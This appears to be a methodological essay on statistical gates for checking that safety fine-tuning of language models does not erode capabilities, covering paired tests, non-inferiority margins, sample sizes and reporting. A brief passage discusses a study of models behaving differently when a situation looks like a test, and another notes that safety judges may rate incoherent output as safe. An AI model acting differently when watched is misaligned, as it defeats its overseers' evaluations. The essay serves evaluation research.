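The model may also have lost a capability that no benchmark in the gate measures. In a study of forgetting by Thede and colleagues, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.7% on IFEval and 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A gate that tested only knowledge and instruction following would have passed this model.

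Their framework, *CapTrack*, uses 28 existing benchmarks and sorts abilities into three groups:

- What a model can do under ideal prompting, such as reasoning, or answering the same question when somebody rephrases it.
- What it does by default, such as how readily it answers, how long its answers are and how much it hedges.
- How reliably it carries out instructions, including using tools, producing valid formats and keeping to commitments made earlier in a conversation.

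Safety training deliberately changes the second group, which MMLU and GSM8K barely measure. Several of the framework's tests are easy to add to a gate. One counts refusals of harmless mathematics problems. Another uses ordinary knowledge questions but requires the answers in a fixed structure, and checks whether a program can read them. This distinguishes a loss of knowledge from a loss of the ability to format an answer.

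*CapTrack* also provides an outside standard for the size of a decline. Thede and colleagues measure change relative to the original score and call a loss of 10% to 20% "major". A 10-point fall from 70% would count as major, because it is a relative loss of about 14%. The labels are their own convention, though, and are not based on evidence about users.

In experiments on seven models, supervised training on example answers caused more drift than preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training could also restore some of what the supervised stage had lost. The experiments covered legal and medical training, so this ranking may not hold for safety training.

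The safety score can hide lost capability. Fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful requests incoherently, and automated judges are unreliable on such text. In the jailbreak rubric that Chen and colleagues used for their conversational audits, the safest rating is for a clear refusal with no usable harmful content. Gibberish has no usable content either, so a judge might well rate it as safe. A capability gate should catch a model that produces gibberish everywhere, at least on GSM8K and IFEval, where the model has to write. It won't catch a model that produces gibberish only when a request looks harmful, because none of the gate's 700 questions is meant to look harmful. To find that fault, somebody has to read a sample of the responses that the safety judge approved.

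## Why small declines inside the threshold matter

A gate with a cut-off of 13 points passes a model that has lost nothing, and it usually passes one that has lost 10 points too. A decline below the cut-off can still matter if it recurs across runs, if later interventions add to it, if the model has to do tasks with many steps, or if the whole loss falls on a few kinds of request. The strength of the evidence for these four concerns varies widely, and a large enough safety gain can outweigh any of them.

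### Ten declines out of ten

IFEval scores fell in all ten of Chen and colleagues' main runs. If training had no effect, and the runs were independent and equally likely to show a rise or a fall, the chance of ten falls would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Together, the runs are strong evidence of a real decline, even if no single run is convincing.

However, the runs were not independent, because they shared five starting scores, and a starting score that was high by chance makes every run that uses it look worse. Qwen3.5-2B was used in three runs, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Olmo-3-7B in two each, and Gemma-2-2B in one. The most cautious correction is to count each model once, as if its runs always moved together. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all five models would fall with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

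That goes too far, because each trained model's score also has noise of its own. If training changed nothing, the four Qwen scores (one from before training and three from after) would be four noisy readings of the same ability. The score from before training would be the highest of the four one time in four. For a model with two runs the chance is one in three, and for Gemma it is one in two. Ignoring ties, the chance that all five starting models come out on top is

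1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/216

This calculation also does not account for all ten runs using the same 200 prompts. Training might make a model worse at some kinds of instruction and better at others, with no overall effect. If the sample happened to contain too many of the kinds that got worse, IFEval scores would fall in every run. Testing the same models on IFEval's unused prompts would help show whether this happened.

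The ten results are also evidence about one family of methods, not safety training in general. 74% of the methods the agents proposed used training data that drew on the model's own outputs.

### Combining results

Counting declines ignores their size. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the losses and gains from several benchmarks into one p-value. As before, b is the number of losses and c is the number of gains.

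| Method | Calculation | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Add up b and c over all benchmarks and run one paired test | Every benchmark falls a little |
| Largest drop | Find the benchmark with the largest (b − c)/√(b + c), then simulate how often chance alone would produce a value that large on any of them | Only one benchmark falls |
| Fisher's method | Run a paired test on each benchmark, add up −2 ln(p), and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark | The pattern is unknown |

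Kübler and colleagues checked these recommendations on simulated data with up to 20 benchmarks and 10% churn. The pooled test was the most sensitive when every benchmark fell by 0.4 points, while the largest-drop test was the most sensitive when only one benchmark fell, by 1.6 points. Fisher's method ranked between them in sensitivity in both cases, but it requires the benchmarks to be independent samples.

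The compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B that lost only 0.11 points shows how much the choice of test can matter. Over six benchmarks it had 577 losses and 549 gains, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21. But on GPQA it had 17 losses and only 4 gains, a decline hidden in the pooled result because gains outnumbered losses by 25 on the much larger MMLU-Pro. The largest-drop test gave p = 0.014 after correcting for selecting the worst of six benchmarks, and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013.

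Kübler and colleagues' rule marks a model as degraded if any one of the three tests does. This could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%, though in their simulations it usually stayed well below that. A developer who knows what kind of damage to expect can avoid the problem by choosing one test in advance.

For a single safety-training run, the largest-drop test seems best. In the Anthropic study, MMLU was flat or higher in eight of the ten runs, so pooling it with IFEval would have diluted the IFEval decline. For a series of runs, the natural choice is to pool the IFEval results across runs.

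The published figures allow a rough version of that pooled test. The five large falls add up to at least 100 prompts, and the other five runs lost at least one prompt each. That makes at least 105 net losses in 2,000 results, an average fall of more than 5 points. With 20% churn and independent runs, the standard deviation from chance would be 20 prompts. The shared starting scores raise it to about 25, if the starting and trained models contribute equally to the noise. The total is at least four standard deviations from zero, and it would be nearly three even with 42% churn.

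A gate that tests each run separately will never detect this pattern, no matter how many runs go through it. To detect it, a developer can keep a running count of losses and gains across all the models that pass the gate, and test the total from time to time. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator has already marked every prompt.

### Losses that add up

Developers rarely train a model for safety only once. They fix one problem, release the result, and start the next fix from that model. If each gate compares the new version only with the previous one, a decline in capability that passes one gate lowers the baseline for the next.

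Suppose a model starts at 70% on IFEval and each of five interventions lowers its score by 4 points. The gate uses 200 prompts and the non-overlap rule. For simplicity, assume every measured score equals the true one.

| Version | Score | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | | |
| 1 | 66% | Passes, 4 points down | Passes, 4 points down |
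| 2 | 62% | Passes, 4 points down | Passes, 8 points down |
| 3 | 58% | Passes, 4 points down | Passes, 12 points down |
| 4 | 54% | Passes, 4 points down | Fails, 16 points down |
| 5 | 50% | Passes, 4 points down | Fails, 20 points down |

The final model has lost 20 points, even though each version passed the gate that compared it with its predecessor. With realistic noise, all five versions would still pass more than 99% of the time. Under a paired test with 20% churn, each version would pass about 65% of the time, and all five would pass only about 11% of the time if the results were independent. Comparing each version with the original model is better still, because the paired test would then usually reject version 2, which is 8 points down, even if churn against the original had grown to 30%.

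The Anthropic runs did not have this problem, because every run started from an untrained model, but they show how it could arise. The jailbreak run and the privacy run both used Phi-4-mini, and each lowered its IFEval score by 9.5 to 12 points. A developer who wanted both fixes might apply one after the other. If the losses added up, the model would lose 19 to 24 points while passing the gate at each step. Nobody has tested whether they would add up. The two methods might cause failures on many of the same prompts, which would make the total loss smaller.

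Fixing several problems in one round of training avoids the chain. Chen and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. They trained against all ten alignment failures at once because fixing one can worsen another, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

### Biocreep

Drug regulators call this problem biocreep when it arises in non-inferiority trials, which are retention tests for drugs. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), an audit for the US Congress, defines it as the concern that successive generations of drugs, each compared with the last, will become steadily less effective until regulators approve one no better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of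 care, each tested only against the one before it.

It is less clear how often this happens. GAO examined 175 applications for new drugs submitted from 2002 to 2009. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 18 of these drugs on the basis of non-inferiority trials, with margins between 5% and 20%. According to *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design*, in Psychiatric News, GAO found that the FDA had kept the risk of biocreep low and that the approved drugs outperformed a placebo. Because the FDA had reviewed whether the older drugs were suitable comparators, this is evidence that careful oversight can prevent biocreep, but it doesn't show that the risk would be low without such oversight.

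Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, are more pessimistic. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than the standard one. In their middle scenario, the median was 56%. That figure depends heavily on the scenario's assumption that 69% of the treatments were worse to begin with. It also counts a treatment as worse however small the difference. The trials filtered out some inferior treatments, but most had margins too wide to make a passing treatment more likely to be better than worse.

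The usual remedy is to compare against a fixed reference. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new drug in a trial network with the same high-quality standard treatment. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* considers progressively shorter courses of one treatment, which is closer to the case of successive versions of one model. The cure rate can erode if each course is compared with the last one that passed, but testing all the durations in one trial prevents this.

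A fixed reference is easier to keep for language models than for drugs. A drug's effect can change as patients and other treatments change, and the FDA warns that a comparison based on old trials may then be misleading. The original model's weights stay the same, so a developer can rerun that model whenever the prompts or software change.

The scorer has to stay fixed as well. This is easy with IFEval's checking program, but harder when another language model does the grading. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced one version of a Mistral model with the next and had it grade research proposals. The new version gave a single score to 93% of them. With a judge like that, almost any two models would look equally good. If a developer has to change the judge, the new one should regrade the original model's saved responses too.

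Comparing a new version only with the original can miss a recent decline. If one update raises IFEval by 6 points and the next lowers it by 6, the score matches the original's, but people who were using the version in between will notice the drop. A developer should therefore compare each new version with both the original and the version it will replace.

A retention gate also needs a fixed reference, but even without one it limits the total loss across successive versions in a way that a collapse gate does not. If five versions in a row each truly stay within a 2-point margin of the one before, the total loss is less than 10 points.

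### Long tasks

A model working as an agent may take dozens of steps, such as reading a file, calling a tool and writing a result in a required format. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, the chance of completing a k-step task is rᵏ.

| Steps | 99% reliability per step | 97% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
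| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

If a model's error rate per step rises from 1% to 3%, its success rate on a 50-step task falls by 39 points. The ratio between the error rates matters more here than the 2-point difference. Because the error rate triples, the length of task that the model finishes half the time shrinks to a third, from about 69 steps to about 23.

Neither assumption holds for real agents. They can notice and correct some mistakes. If an agent corrected half its errors, the figures for 50 steps would be about 78% and 47%, which is still a large gap. Failures also tend to cluster. If the 3% of failures all came from the same 3% of tasks, the model would finish the other 97%, however long they were. Success can also be lower than the formula predicts, for example when an early mistake confuses the model in every later step.

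Putting an IFEval score into this formula would also be wrong. A model that scores 70% on IFEval doesn't fail 30% of its steps as an agent, because IFEval prompts contain deliberately awkward constraints and many agent steps contain no such constraints. No published study seems to test whether a loss on IFEval predicts failures in agents' tasks.

Two benchmarks give reason to doubt that the link is close. *AGENTIF (2025)*, built from real industrial and open-source agents, was created to address the lack of instruction-following tests for realistic agent settings, where instructions are typically long and include tool specifications. *Harness-IF (2026)*, which tests coding agents, classifies IFEval as covering only one source of instructions, with no tool use or multi-turn conversation.

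A model may also satisfy a rule because it would have done so anyway, and IFEval counts that as following the rule. *Harness-IF* raises this problem and therefore includes a score based only on rules that go against what the model does by default. Safety training can change a model's defaults, for example by making its answers shorter, so its IFEval score could change even if it follows instructions just as well as before.

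So the arithmetic is a good reason to test a model on long tasks, but it is not evidence that any of the Anthropic models would fail them. Under the same assumptions, detecting a drop from 99% to 97% with 80% power takes about 600 single steps per model, while detecting the resulting drop from 61% to 22% takes only about 20 tasks of 50 steps. This doesn't reduce the total number of steps, but it requires writing far fewer tasks. The long tasks also include the recoveries and clustered failures that the formula leaves out.

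### Losses that an average hides

Suppose 15 of the 200 prompts in a gate ask for JSON. The starting model gets 12 of them right and the trained model gets only 6 of those 12, while 17 losses and 17 gains cancel out on the other 185 prompts. The overall score falls by 3 points, and of the four rules compared earlier, only the fixed 2-point threshold would reject the model. A paired test on all 200 prompts gives p = 0.21, because the six lost JSON prompts don't stand out from ordinary churn. But the pass rate on JSON prompts has dropped from 80% to 40%, and anyone whose software depends on JSON will consider the model broken.

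Averaging several benchmarks can also hide a large decline on one of them. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Mistral Small with 4-bit weights. Its accuracy fell by 0.87 points over all 25,282 items, but by 5.55 points on IFEval, from 63.96% to 58.41%. IFEval supplies only about 2% of the items, so it has little effect on the total. A simple average of the six benchmark scores gives IFEval more weight, but still falls by only about 1.5 points.

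Improvements on some tests can also hide a loss on another. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares methods for choosing a small, high-quality subset of the training data. These methods improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the model trained on the full set did best on IFEval in all four settings. An average of mostly knowledge tests would have hidden the lower IFEval scores.

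The opposite mistake is to search many categories until one looks bad. The Anthropic sample has 302 instructions in 20 families, about 15 per family, and some family will nearly always show a decline by chance. Six losses and no gains in a family chosen beforehand would have a p-value of 1/64, but the same result is much weaker evidence if the developer chose the family because it was the worst of 20. The largest-drop test corrects for this search, but only roughly here, because instructions in the same prompt share a response.

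A better response to a suspicious category is to write new prompts for it. A hundred new prompts that require JSON would show quite clearly whether the pass rate had really halved. A developer who knows what the model's users depend on can also choose a few important categories in advance and include enough prompts to test each one separately.

This still protects only users whose needs someone anticipated. A benchmark gives every prompt the same weight, however common that kind of request is in real use. The Anthropic sample left out instructions about which language to respond in, so a model that had stopped following them would have lost no points.

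### When a known cost is acceptable

A small decline is not always a reason to reject a model. If a developer rejects a safety fix, the unfixed model keeps complying with disguised harmful requests or revealing personal information. Someone who uses a model for short conversations may also never notice a 3-point fall in its IFEval score.

Drug regulators accept trades of this kind. Under the FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials, a larger loss of effectiveness may be justified if the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. GAO also lists convenience, lower cost and fewer interactions with other drugs as possible benefits. In these cases, the regulator knows what patients lose and what they get in return.

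A comparable statement for the jailbreak run would be that the method closed 67% of the gap to a perfect safety score, but the trained model fully satisfied 19 to 24 fewer of 200 IFEval prompts. The company behind a public chat assistant might well accept that, but a company that uses the model to turn documents into structured data, and sees few hostile users, probably would not. Neither company can decide if it knows only that the model passed a capability gate.

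Even when a safety gain justifies some loss of capability, the loss may be larger than necessary. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each alignment failure and used safety alone to rank those that passed the capability gate, so a slightly less safe method with a much smaller loss on IFEval could have ranked below the winner and been left out of the final report. Publishing the IFEval change for the top few methods would let readers see whether a fix with a smaller loss was available, though with only 200 prompts, differences of a few points could easily be noise.

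A loss that one team accepts should also count in the next team's decision. In the five-step example, even if each team had openly stated its 4-point loss and had a good reason to accept it, the model would still have ended up 20 points worse. The fifth team should therefore justify the whole 20-point loss against the original model, not just the 4 points from its own fix.

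## Showing that a capability is unchanged within a margin

To show that a model has kept a capability, a developer first chooses a margin and works out how many test items it requires. The developer then runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same items, tests the difference in their scores against the margin, and reports that difference with its uncertainty. The calculations take a few lines of code. Choosing the margin is harder because the developer must decide how large a loss users can tolerate, and a small margin may require more items than the benchmark contains.

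### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test passes a model only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, M. If d is the measured fall, that happens when

d + 1.645 × SE < M

with the same standard error as in the paired test, SE = √((churn − d²)/n). A model that has truly lost M points will pass about 5% of the time. The McNemar test can't do this job because it starts from a loss of zero.

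A no-collapse gate with an 80% chance of detecting a loss of M is not enough to show that capability is unchanged within that margin, because it passes 20% of the models that have lost exactly M, four times as many as the non-inferiority test. On the full IFEval with 20% churn and a margin of 4.8 points, the paired no-collapse gate passes any model whose score falls by less than about 3.2 points, while the non-inferiority test passes only those whose score falls by less than about 1.6 points.

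An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain of M or more. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann set out in 1987. Lakens recommends it for showing that an effect is too small to matter. The first test is the non-inferiority test, the second applies the same rule to gains, and the model has to pass both. According to *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER*, a software guide, people who follow this procedure will in the long run be wrong no more often than the chosen error rate, such as 5%.

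Each of the two tests can use the full 5% error rate, because a model cannot have both lost and gained M points. The matching confidence interval is therefore 90%, which leaves 5% beyond each end. Krishnamachari recommends checking the 95% interval instead. That lowers the error rate to 2.5%, but a non-inferiority test then needs about 27% more items for the same chance of passing an unchanged model.

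A non-inferiority test is usually the right choice after safety training, because an improvement is no reason to reject a model. A higher score can still be suspicious, as it was for the version of Tülu 3 trained on checkable instructions. An equivalence test suits changes that should make no difference in either direction, such as moving a model to new hardware.

### Reading the result from an interval

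Both tests depend on where the 90% interval for the loss lies. Non-inferiority requires the upper end to be below the margin M, and equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −M and M.

The five results below are invented and use a margin of 3 points. The brackets mark the ends of each interval, the "o" marks the measured loss, and negative numbers are gains.

```
   gain    -3        0        3    loss

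A            |      [--o---]   |
B            |        |[---o--]|
C            |        |        |  [--o--]
D            |[----------o----------]
E   [--o--]  |        |        |
```

| Model | Prompts | Prompts lost / gained | 90% interval for the loss | Result at a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 104 / 96 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Passes |
| B | 2,000 | 116 / 84 | 0.4 to 2.8 | Passes, with a real decline inside the margin |
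| C | 2,000 | 150 / 50 | 3.9 to 6.1 | Fails, because the loss exceeds the margin |
| D | 200 | 11 / 9 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Inconclusive |
| E | 2,000 | 50 / 150 | −6.1 to −3.9 | Passes for non-inferiority, fails for equivalence |

A no-collapse gate with the paired test would reject model B (p ≈ 0.014) and pass model D (p ≈ 0.41), while a retention gate would pass B and reject D. B has almost certainly lost some capability, but it passes the retention gate because the developer decided beforehand that a loss of that size was acceptable. D may have lost nothing, but it fails because 200 prompts are too few to show that any loss is within the margin.

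Inconclusive results are common. Singh applied a 2-point equivalence test to published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Among the older, community-made models, 69% of comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Among newer models from one vendor, the figure was 78%, even though the newer compression methods were much gentler.

A retention gate has to stop a model whose result is inconclusive, but an inconclusive result doesn't mean the model is damaged. The verdicts in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) reflect this. Its non-inferiority test checks whether a classifier's accuracy on a new user's data has dropped by more than a set margin, and the only possible results are "suitable" and "inconclusive". For a capability gate, a failure like C's is worth reporting separately from one like D's, because more prompts might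 let D pass but will almost certainly not help C.

Adding prompts until the model passes would raise the error rate above 5%, because each repeated test gives the model another chance to pass by luck. A developer who gets an inconclusive result can plan one larger test, using only new prompts, and report both tests.

### Choosing the margin

Krishnamachari advises tying the margin to something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of picking a round number. If a company sends a model 10,000 formatting requests a day and has staff to repair 200 more failures than it gets now, its margin is 2 percentage points. This calculation works only if the test prompts resemble the company's requests, so such a company would do better to build the test from its own prompts than to use IFEval.

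Drug developers who follow the FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials set a margin in two steps. They first estimate how much better the older drug is than a placebo, because a new drug that lost all of that advantage would be no better than the placebo. They then use clinical judgement to decide how much of the advantage it would be acceptable to lose. A model developer can set a margin in a similar way. If the starting model scores 70% and the model it replaced scored 64%, the margin should be smaller than 6 points, because a 6-point drop would cancel the whole improvement.

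A large safety gain can justify a wider margin, but the developer should decide how much wider before seeing the safety or capability results. For example, the developer could set a margin of 3 points for a method that closes at least half of the safety gap and 1 point for any other. Without such a rule, a team that has just found an effective fix will be tempted to widen the margin to excuse the capability it lost.

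Noise can justify a margin only if users already experience it. When Kübler and colleagues moved an unchanged model to different hardware or software, its overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points. A loss of that size is hard to object to, because a vendor could cause a similar change by switching machines. Sampling error from a small test does not justify a margin. If 200 prompts leave an uncertainty of 5 points either way, that is a reason to use more prompts, since users will feel a 5-point loss even if the test is too small to detect it.

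Meeting a margin chosen after seeing the data is much weaker evidence that capability is unchanged. Model D's interval ends at 4.7 points, so a developer who sees this and then sets a 5-point margin will pass the model. A developer could pass any model this way by setting the margin just beyond the end of its interval.

The interval remains valid, however, so a developer who declared no margin can still report the largest loss consistent with the data and let readers judge whether it is small. Zhang and Yang report their negative results this way. In one experiment, they gave two versions of a judge model the same background facts to see whether this would bring their scores closer together. The measured effect was 0.060 standard deviations, and they report that their equivalence test excludes effects of 0.143 or more.

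### The number of items

Suppose that training changed nothing. The measured fall then varies around zero with a standard error of √(churn/n), and the model passes if the fall is less than M − 1.645 × SE. A bell-curve variable is less than 0.842 standard errors above its mean 80% of the time. An unchanged model therefore has an 80% chance of passing when

M − 1.645 × SE = 0.842 × SE

Adding 1.645 × SE to both sides gives M = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(churn/n), and solving for n gives

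n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / M²

Here churn and M are proportions, so a 2-point margin is 0.02. An equivalence test uses 1.282 instead of 0.842 because an unchanged model can fail it by appearing either too bad or too good, and each of these errors must happen no more than 10% of the time.

| Margin | Non-inferiority, 5% churn | Non-inferiority, 10% churn | Non-inferiority, 20% churn | Equivalence, 20% churn |
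|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,370 | 17,130 |
| 2 points | 775 | 1,545 | 3,090 | 4,280 |
| 3 points | 345 | 685 | 1,370 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 125 | 245 | 495 | 685 |

IFEval has 541 prompts. At 20% churn, that is enough for a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, but a 3-point margin needs two and a half times as many prompts and a 2-point margin nearly six times as many. These counts are for a paired test. With two separate samples, the 2-point margin would need about 6,500 prompts, more than twice as many as with pairing.

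These numbers are minimums because they assume that the model has lost nothing and that it only has to pass one benchmark. If the model's true loss is 1 point and the margin is 3, the test has to distinguish a loss of 1 from a loss of 3, so the developer needs about 3,090 prompts instead of 1,370. The numbers also give only an 80% chance of passing each benchmark. If a gate requires passing three benchmarks and the results are independent, an unchanged model will pass all three only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 56% more prompts on each benchmark.

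Singh provides certification tables that apply the same formula to churn measured in compressed models. Singh says the resulting sample sizes give 80% power for equivalence testing, but the formula uses 0.842. By the calculation above, that gives 80% power for the one-sided test and only about 60% for two-sided equivalence, because an unchanged model fails in each direction 20% of the time. The tables are therefore correct for non-inferiority, but equivalence requires samples about 39% larger.

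| Benchmark | Median churn under compression | Items for a 2-point margin (non-inferiority) | Items in the full test | Items in the Anthropic gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 541 | 200 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,319 | 200 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 14,042 | 300 |

A harder benchmark can need fewer items. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only 749 items for the same margin, because compression changed fewer of its results.

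The IFEval figure is probably too low for safety training. It comes from only eight comparisons, and Singh calls it indicative. Kübler and colleagues changed only the hardware, and even the IFEval churn they measured would require about 1,000 prompts. A developer can use 800 as a first guess and replace it after measuring churn on an early candidate.

### When the benchmark is too small

The simplest solution is to accept a wider margin and state it. For the full IFEval, the smallest workable margin is about 4.8 points at 20% churn, which is the loss that the paired test detects 80% of the time. The developer can support a claim of "no more than 5 points lost", though it may be less attractive than "capability preserved".

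Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed if much of the churn comes from random sampling. Singh derives, but did not test, a version of the formula for graded scores, which replaces churn with the variance of the difference on each item. A prompt's average pass rate over several responses is a graded score. If all of a 20% churn came from sampling, averaging four responses per prompt from each model would reduce the requirement for a 2-point margin from 3,090 prompts to about 770. If none of it did, the extra responses would not reduce the requirement. Running the starting model twice at the planned temperature shows roughly how much of the churn comes from sampling.

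Writing new prompts is more work but helps in either case. IFEval's checking programs work on any prompt that uses the same types of instruction, so a developer can extend the benchmark with the recipe Zhou and colleagues used to build it. The new prompts have to be more than rewordings of the old ones. Six rewordings of each IFEval prompt would give 3,246 prompts, but a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. Krishnamachari uses the term "pseudoreplication" for counting such results as independent and warns that it can make intervals absurdly narrow.

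Adding items from other benchmarks also makes the interval narrower, but the claim would then be about average performance, not instruction following.

### A 10-point fall on 200 prompts

In the earlier example, the model lost 30 of 200 prompts and gained 10, so its score fell by 10 points with 20% churn. The standard error of the drop is √((0.20 − 0.10²)/200), or 3.1 points, which gives a 90% interval of 4.9 to 15.1 points.

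At a margin of 4 points or less, the model fails, as model C did, because the whole interval lies above the margin. At a margin between 5 and 15 points, the result is inconclusive. A developer could claim that the capability was retained only if they had declared beforehand that losing more than 15 points was acceptable. The same model passes the Anthropic gate.

Chen and colleagues do not report churn for their ten runs, but the minimum can be calculated from the fall in score. The smallest of the five large IFEval falls was 9.5 points, or 19 prompts. If the trained model passed no prompts that the original model had failed, churn would be at its minimum and the interval would be as narrow as possible, but the interval would still extend to a loss of about 12.9 points. With 20% churn, it would extend to 14.6 points.

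The benchmarks that held steady are also weak evidence that capability was retained. Suppose a model got the same MMLU score on the gate's 300 questions before and after training. With 14% churn, Singh's median for MMLU, the test could not exclude a loss of 3.5 points. That is reassuring about collapse, but not enough for someone who needs to exclude a 2-point loss.

### What published claims declare

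Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, from method papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's rules, which left 16.

None of the 16 declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was a result of the test rather than a limit set beforehand. None released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim, although three did so for other tasks. Without those results, nobody outside the company or research group can run the paired test.

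Even so, ten of the 11 claims that could be assessed had enough items for a 2-point margin. Another five gave too little usable information to assess. Correcting for two-sided power would not change the result for the ten, because each test could detect a difference of 1 point or less. The remaining claim, from the paper on the compression method GPTQ, was tested on 1,838 items. Singh estimated that it needed 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if churn had been slightly lower.

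The audit is small and covers one field, and Singh had to estimate churn because no source reported it. It also assesses only the evidence, so the claims may well be true. But if the pattern is typical, many developers already run large enough tests and could support a retention claim just by stating a margin in advance and publishing a file of results.

Taking a margin from the data is risky, as the history of this audit shows. Singh first applied a margin of 2 points to every claim and found one test too small. On a second reading of the protocol, Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, and the number of tests found too small rose to five. Singh later withdrew that reading, because a measured difference is not a limit anyone chose, and returned to the original count of one.

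### Reporting the result

Singh proposes five lines for any report that two models perform equally well:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. Give the sample size next to the size required.
5. Release the results for every item.

The last line is the most useful, because a reader who has those results can recompute the others and apply a different margin. Singh estimates that the file for a few thousand items takes only a few megabytes. The fourth line, the required size, matters least once the test is finished, because it is a planning figure and the interval already shows whether the test was precise enough. For a safety-tuned model, the report should also name the starting model.

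A second reporting standard deals with safety fine-tuning directly. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, address claims that a training method reduces the difference between a model's behaviour in what looks like a test and its behaviour in ordinary use. A method has to pass four checks:

- The reduction is larger than chance would explain.
- It also appears on questions about new subjects.
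- The change in the weights fits the mechanism that the developer claims.
- The method works on a second task.

The card has a separate line for any loss of accuracy in ordinary use, with a confidence interval.

Konrad and colleagues filled in 46 entries, mostly for Gemma-2-2B. None passed all four checks, though only one had results for all four. The method that came closest reduced the difference by 15.6 points on the main test questions but only 5.2 on new subjects. Accuracy in ordinary use fell from 52.9% to 41.0%, a loss of 11.9 points (95% interval 2.1 to 22.5). The interval is wide because the 960 test results came from only 48 questions, each asked in 20 wordings, and the calculation correctly groups the wordings of each question.

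The card makes this loss easy to see, which is better than reporting only a "pass". But it sets no limit on the loss, so a method could pass all four checks and still lower accuracy by 12 points. Konrad and colleagues leave it to users to add a minimum. A non-inferiority test with a declared margin would be a natural fifth check.

Whatever the format, the wording should match the result. The sentences below use the invented models from the diagram and the 10-point fall.

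| Result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Inside the margin (A) | "IFEval fell by 0.4 points (90% interval: 0.8 up to 1.6 down), within the 3-point margin we declared before testing." |
| Real decline inside the margin (B) | "Instruction following declined by 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8), which is less than our declared margin of 3." |
| Loss larger than the margin (C) | "Training lowered IFEval by 5.0 points (3.9 to 6.1), more than our declared margin of 3." |
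| Inconclusive (D) | "We could not show that instruction following was retained. IFEval fell by 1.0 point on 200 prompts, and the loss could be as large as 4.7." |
| No margin declared (A's data) | "We set no margin in advance. The data exclude a loss of more than 1.6 points." |
| Collapse gate only | "The model passed a gate that rejects falls of more than about 13 points. IFEval fell by 10 points (4.9 to 15.1)." |

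An abstract can state the margin too, because "IFEval retained to within 3 points" is about as short as "general capabilities preserved". The same sentence can state the benefit, as in Krishnamachari's example of a scheduler that matches a heavier one to within 2% while using 40% less computing power. For a safety method, the benefit would be the share of the safety gap closed.

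## What happens to a gate when many candidates are tried against it

A capability gate's error rates apply to one model, tested once. An automated search may put hundreds of models through the same gate and keep the safest one that passes. That model has often lost more capability than a typical passing model, for two reasons. If a method can make a model safer by reducing its capability, the search favours methods that reduce it as much as the gate allows. And when many damaged models are tested, a few pass by luck.

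### Why the winner sits at the edge

Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, 20 at each of four levels of damage, and that each IFEval point a method loses closes two more points of the safety gap. These figures are invented. The gate uses the non-overlap rule on 200 prompts with 20% churn, so its cut-off is about 13 points.

| True loss | Safety gap closed | Chance that one candidate passes | Expected passes out of 20 |
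|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Over 99.9% | 20 |
| 5 points | 50% | Over 99% | 20 |
| 10 points | 60% | 85% | 17 |
| 15 points | 70% | 28% | 5 or 6 |

A single candidate with a 15-point loss fails 72% of the time. But if the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72²⁰, or about 99.9%. The search keeps the safest model that passes, so the model it keeps will almost always have lost 15 points, even though the average passing candidate has lost less than 6.

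The winner's test result understates its capability loss. A model with a true loss of 15 points passes only when its measured loss happens to fall below the cut-off, and the measured losses in those cases average about 11 points.

A more sensitive gate has the same problem at smaller losses. The paired test passes 6% of models with a 10-point loss, but when 20 such models are tried, at least one passes 71% of the time. A model that has lost exactly the margin passes a retention gate 5% of the time, and at least one of 20 such models passes 64% of the time.

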